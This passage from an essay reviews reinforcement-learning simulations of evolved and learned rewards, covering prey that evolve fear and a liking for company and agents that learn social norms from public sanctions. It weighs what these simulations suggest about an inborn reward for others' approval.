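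Other knowledge depended on the agent's own history. In a world with three objects, A was worth anything from −1 to 1, B was always bad or worthless, and C was always worthless or mildly good. In a life where A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1, the reward function led the agent to try both and then return to A, and discouraged it from visiting B throughout. In another world, the best and worst objects swapped every 250 rounds. A few rounds before each swap, the reward function began to penalise the object that was still the best, so the agent became less committed to choosing it and adapted faster.

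The learned rewards also worked for agents that used a different learning rule or had different bodies, such as ones with left and right reversed or with the ability to move diagonally. Methods that passed on behaviour instead of rewards did poorly when the controls were reversed. When nothing changed, though, one of them did better than the learned rewards, because its agents could act well from the start. Zheng and colleagues conclude that rewards store what to achieve, and behaviour how to achieve it. If so, evolution should favour inborn rewards over inborn behaviour when bodies or surroundings vary but the useful goals stay the same.

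Their reward function is also a poor model of inborn signals because it retains information from the agent's whole lifetime. It therefore does some of the learning that Byrnes assigns to the Learning Subsystem. A signal from the hypothalamus that tracked which of several objects had proved best would need a great deal of circuitry.

Inborn rewards may also become less important over generations. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) proposes that agents first discover useful behaviours by learning from reward. Mutations then let other information influence learning, and selection keeps the helpful mutations, so later generations depend less on reward to learn the same behaviours.

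### Prey that came to like company

In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) simulated the evolution of rewards among up to 450 prey and 50 predators. An animal's energy affected its chances of dying and of reproducing, and the researchers assigned no fitness scores. Offspring inherited their parent's reward weights for eating, moving, being near prey and being near predators, with small random changes, but they inherited no behaviour.

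A nearby predator adds 0.1 × weight × closeness to a prey animal's reward at every step, where closeness runs from 0 to 1. With a weight of −20, a predator at a closeness of 0.5 lowers the prey's reward by 1 at every step. Kanagawa and Doya argue that this fear has to be inborn because an animal can't learn from being eaten.

The simulation ran five times, for 473 to 501 generations of prey. In most runs, prey evolved a liking for the sight of other prey, which led them to form groups. Fear of predators was less consistent. In two runs, most prey evolved a positive reward weight for predators and an especially strong liking for each other. The researchers suspect that safety in groups had made individual fear less necessary. In another run, the population split into a lineage that grouped together and a lineage that avoided predators, and the second eventually outnumbered the first.

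When predators had wider mouths, both fear and liking for company grew stronger. When food was scarcer, company became less rewarding. Prey did not evolve a fear of motionless pits, which cost them 10 units of energy when they needed about 10 to 20 to survive. Kanagawa and Doya take this as a sign that active hunters matter for the evolution of fear. But the pits neither moved nor killed outright, and the experiment doesn't show which of these differences from predators mattered.

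These results support an inborn reward for being near others when that gives protection, and they show that the same pressures can produce different social rewards in different runs. They do not establish an inborn reward for others' regard, because the prey responded only to how close others were.

### Agents that learn what the group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built a social reward into their agents by hand. In one of their two games, 16 agents shared a field of red, green and blue berries. Each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered, so the group did best by planting a single colour. But half of the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, the other half got twice as much from green, and all of them preferred eating berries to planting them.

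Agents could zap each other. One zap froze the victim for 25 steps, and a second soon after took away 10 points. An agent took on the colour of whatever it had last planted and tended to turn grey after eating, so others could see who had been working.

| Built in | Learned |
|---|---|
| Berries are rewarding and zaps are costly | What to plant and when to stop eating |
| A zap counts as disapproval, and every agent has access to a record of all zaps | Which kinds of behaviour the group tends to zap |
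| A reward of 0.2 for zapping someone the group would probably zap, and a penalty of 0.4 for any other zap | Whom to zap |

The agents learned to predict the group's disapproval from images of the scene just before each opportunity to zap. Agents may, by chance, zap grey neighbours slightly more often than red ones. Once an agent's predictor gives a grey neighbour a score of at least 0.5, zapping it brings a reward, while zapping a red one brings a penalty. Agents then zap grey neighbours more, which strengthens the prediction and makes eating without planting less rewarding.

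In 20 runs, groups with the built-in reward settled on one colour more often than groups without it, and they earned more even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment. Agents without it zapped about as much in total, so the improvement came from a change in whom the agents zapped. In the other game, where agents had to agree on which kind of pollution to clean up, the built-in reward also raised earnings.

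Some groups settled on a poor norm, blue berries, which no agent preferred. The norms were also fragile when the predictors kept learning. The group's earnings rose early and then fell, possibly because once every agent obeyed, the predictors saw no more offences and lost the ability to recognise them. The researchers therefore stopped the predictors from learning partway through. Agents that learned only from the zaps they saw themselves did better than agents without the reward, but worse than agents with the full record.

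Unlike Byrnes's Approval Reward, this built-in reward gives the agents nothing for being liked. They follow the norm because zaps reduce their reward, so they should stop following it if zaps became harmless, whereas people who wanted approval might continue.

The simulation bears on the question of who would punish first. The agents already zapped each other to compete for berries, much as Byrnes's two sisters quarrel over dinner, and the predictors could turn accidental patterns in these fights into a rule. But the researchers built in the motive to punish in line with the group, so the simulation doesn't show that evolution would produce it. The motive also doesn't depend on an audience, so people who had it should punish in private too. Heyes's review suggests that people in Western countries seldom do.

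### Regard, money and the missing detectors

These simulations suggest when an inborn reward for others' regard would be useful. People in every society depend on others' goodwill, but a child's popularity with other children may bring little that the parents don't already provide. Childhood would then resemble the first half of the box-opening agent's life, and a child who enjoyed being liked would practise winning friends before needing them. However, children may not need the inborn reward if they learn to value regard early enough.

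Money is a much worse candidate for an inborn reward because it is too recent and because what serves as money depends on what other people will accept, as in the trading game of Lefebvre and colleagues. Evolution could at most have produced an inborn reward for something more general, such as having a reserve.

The simulated worlds are also far simpler than the one in which people evolved. With five possible rewards for each situation, seven situations would give 78,125 reward functions, which a computer can check one by one, but twenty would give about 95 trillion. Even a more efficient search could use only the features that the designers had supplied.

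Singh and colleagues gave their reward function an input that meant "half open", and the prey had sensors that distinguished prey from predators. The designers of both simulations had therefore already solved the grounding problem that Byrnes raises. The berry-planting agents come closer to facing it, because they had to learn from images which behaviour the group disapproved of. But the game recorded every zap for them and used colours to mark who had been working, and the researchers chose the reward. To test whether a circuit like Approval Reward could evolve, a simulation would have to let each agent form its own ideas of other agents' feelings, and let evolution find a way to attach reward to those ideas.
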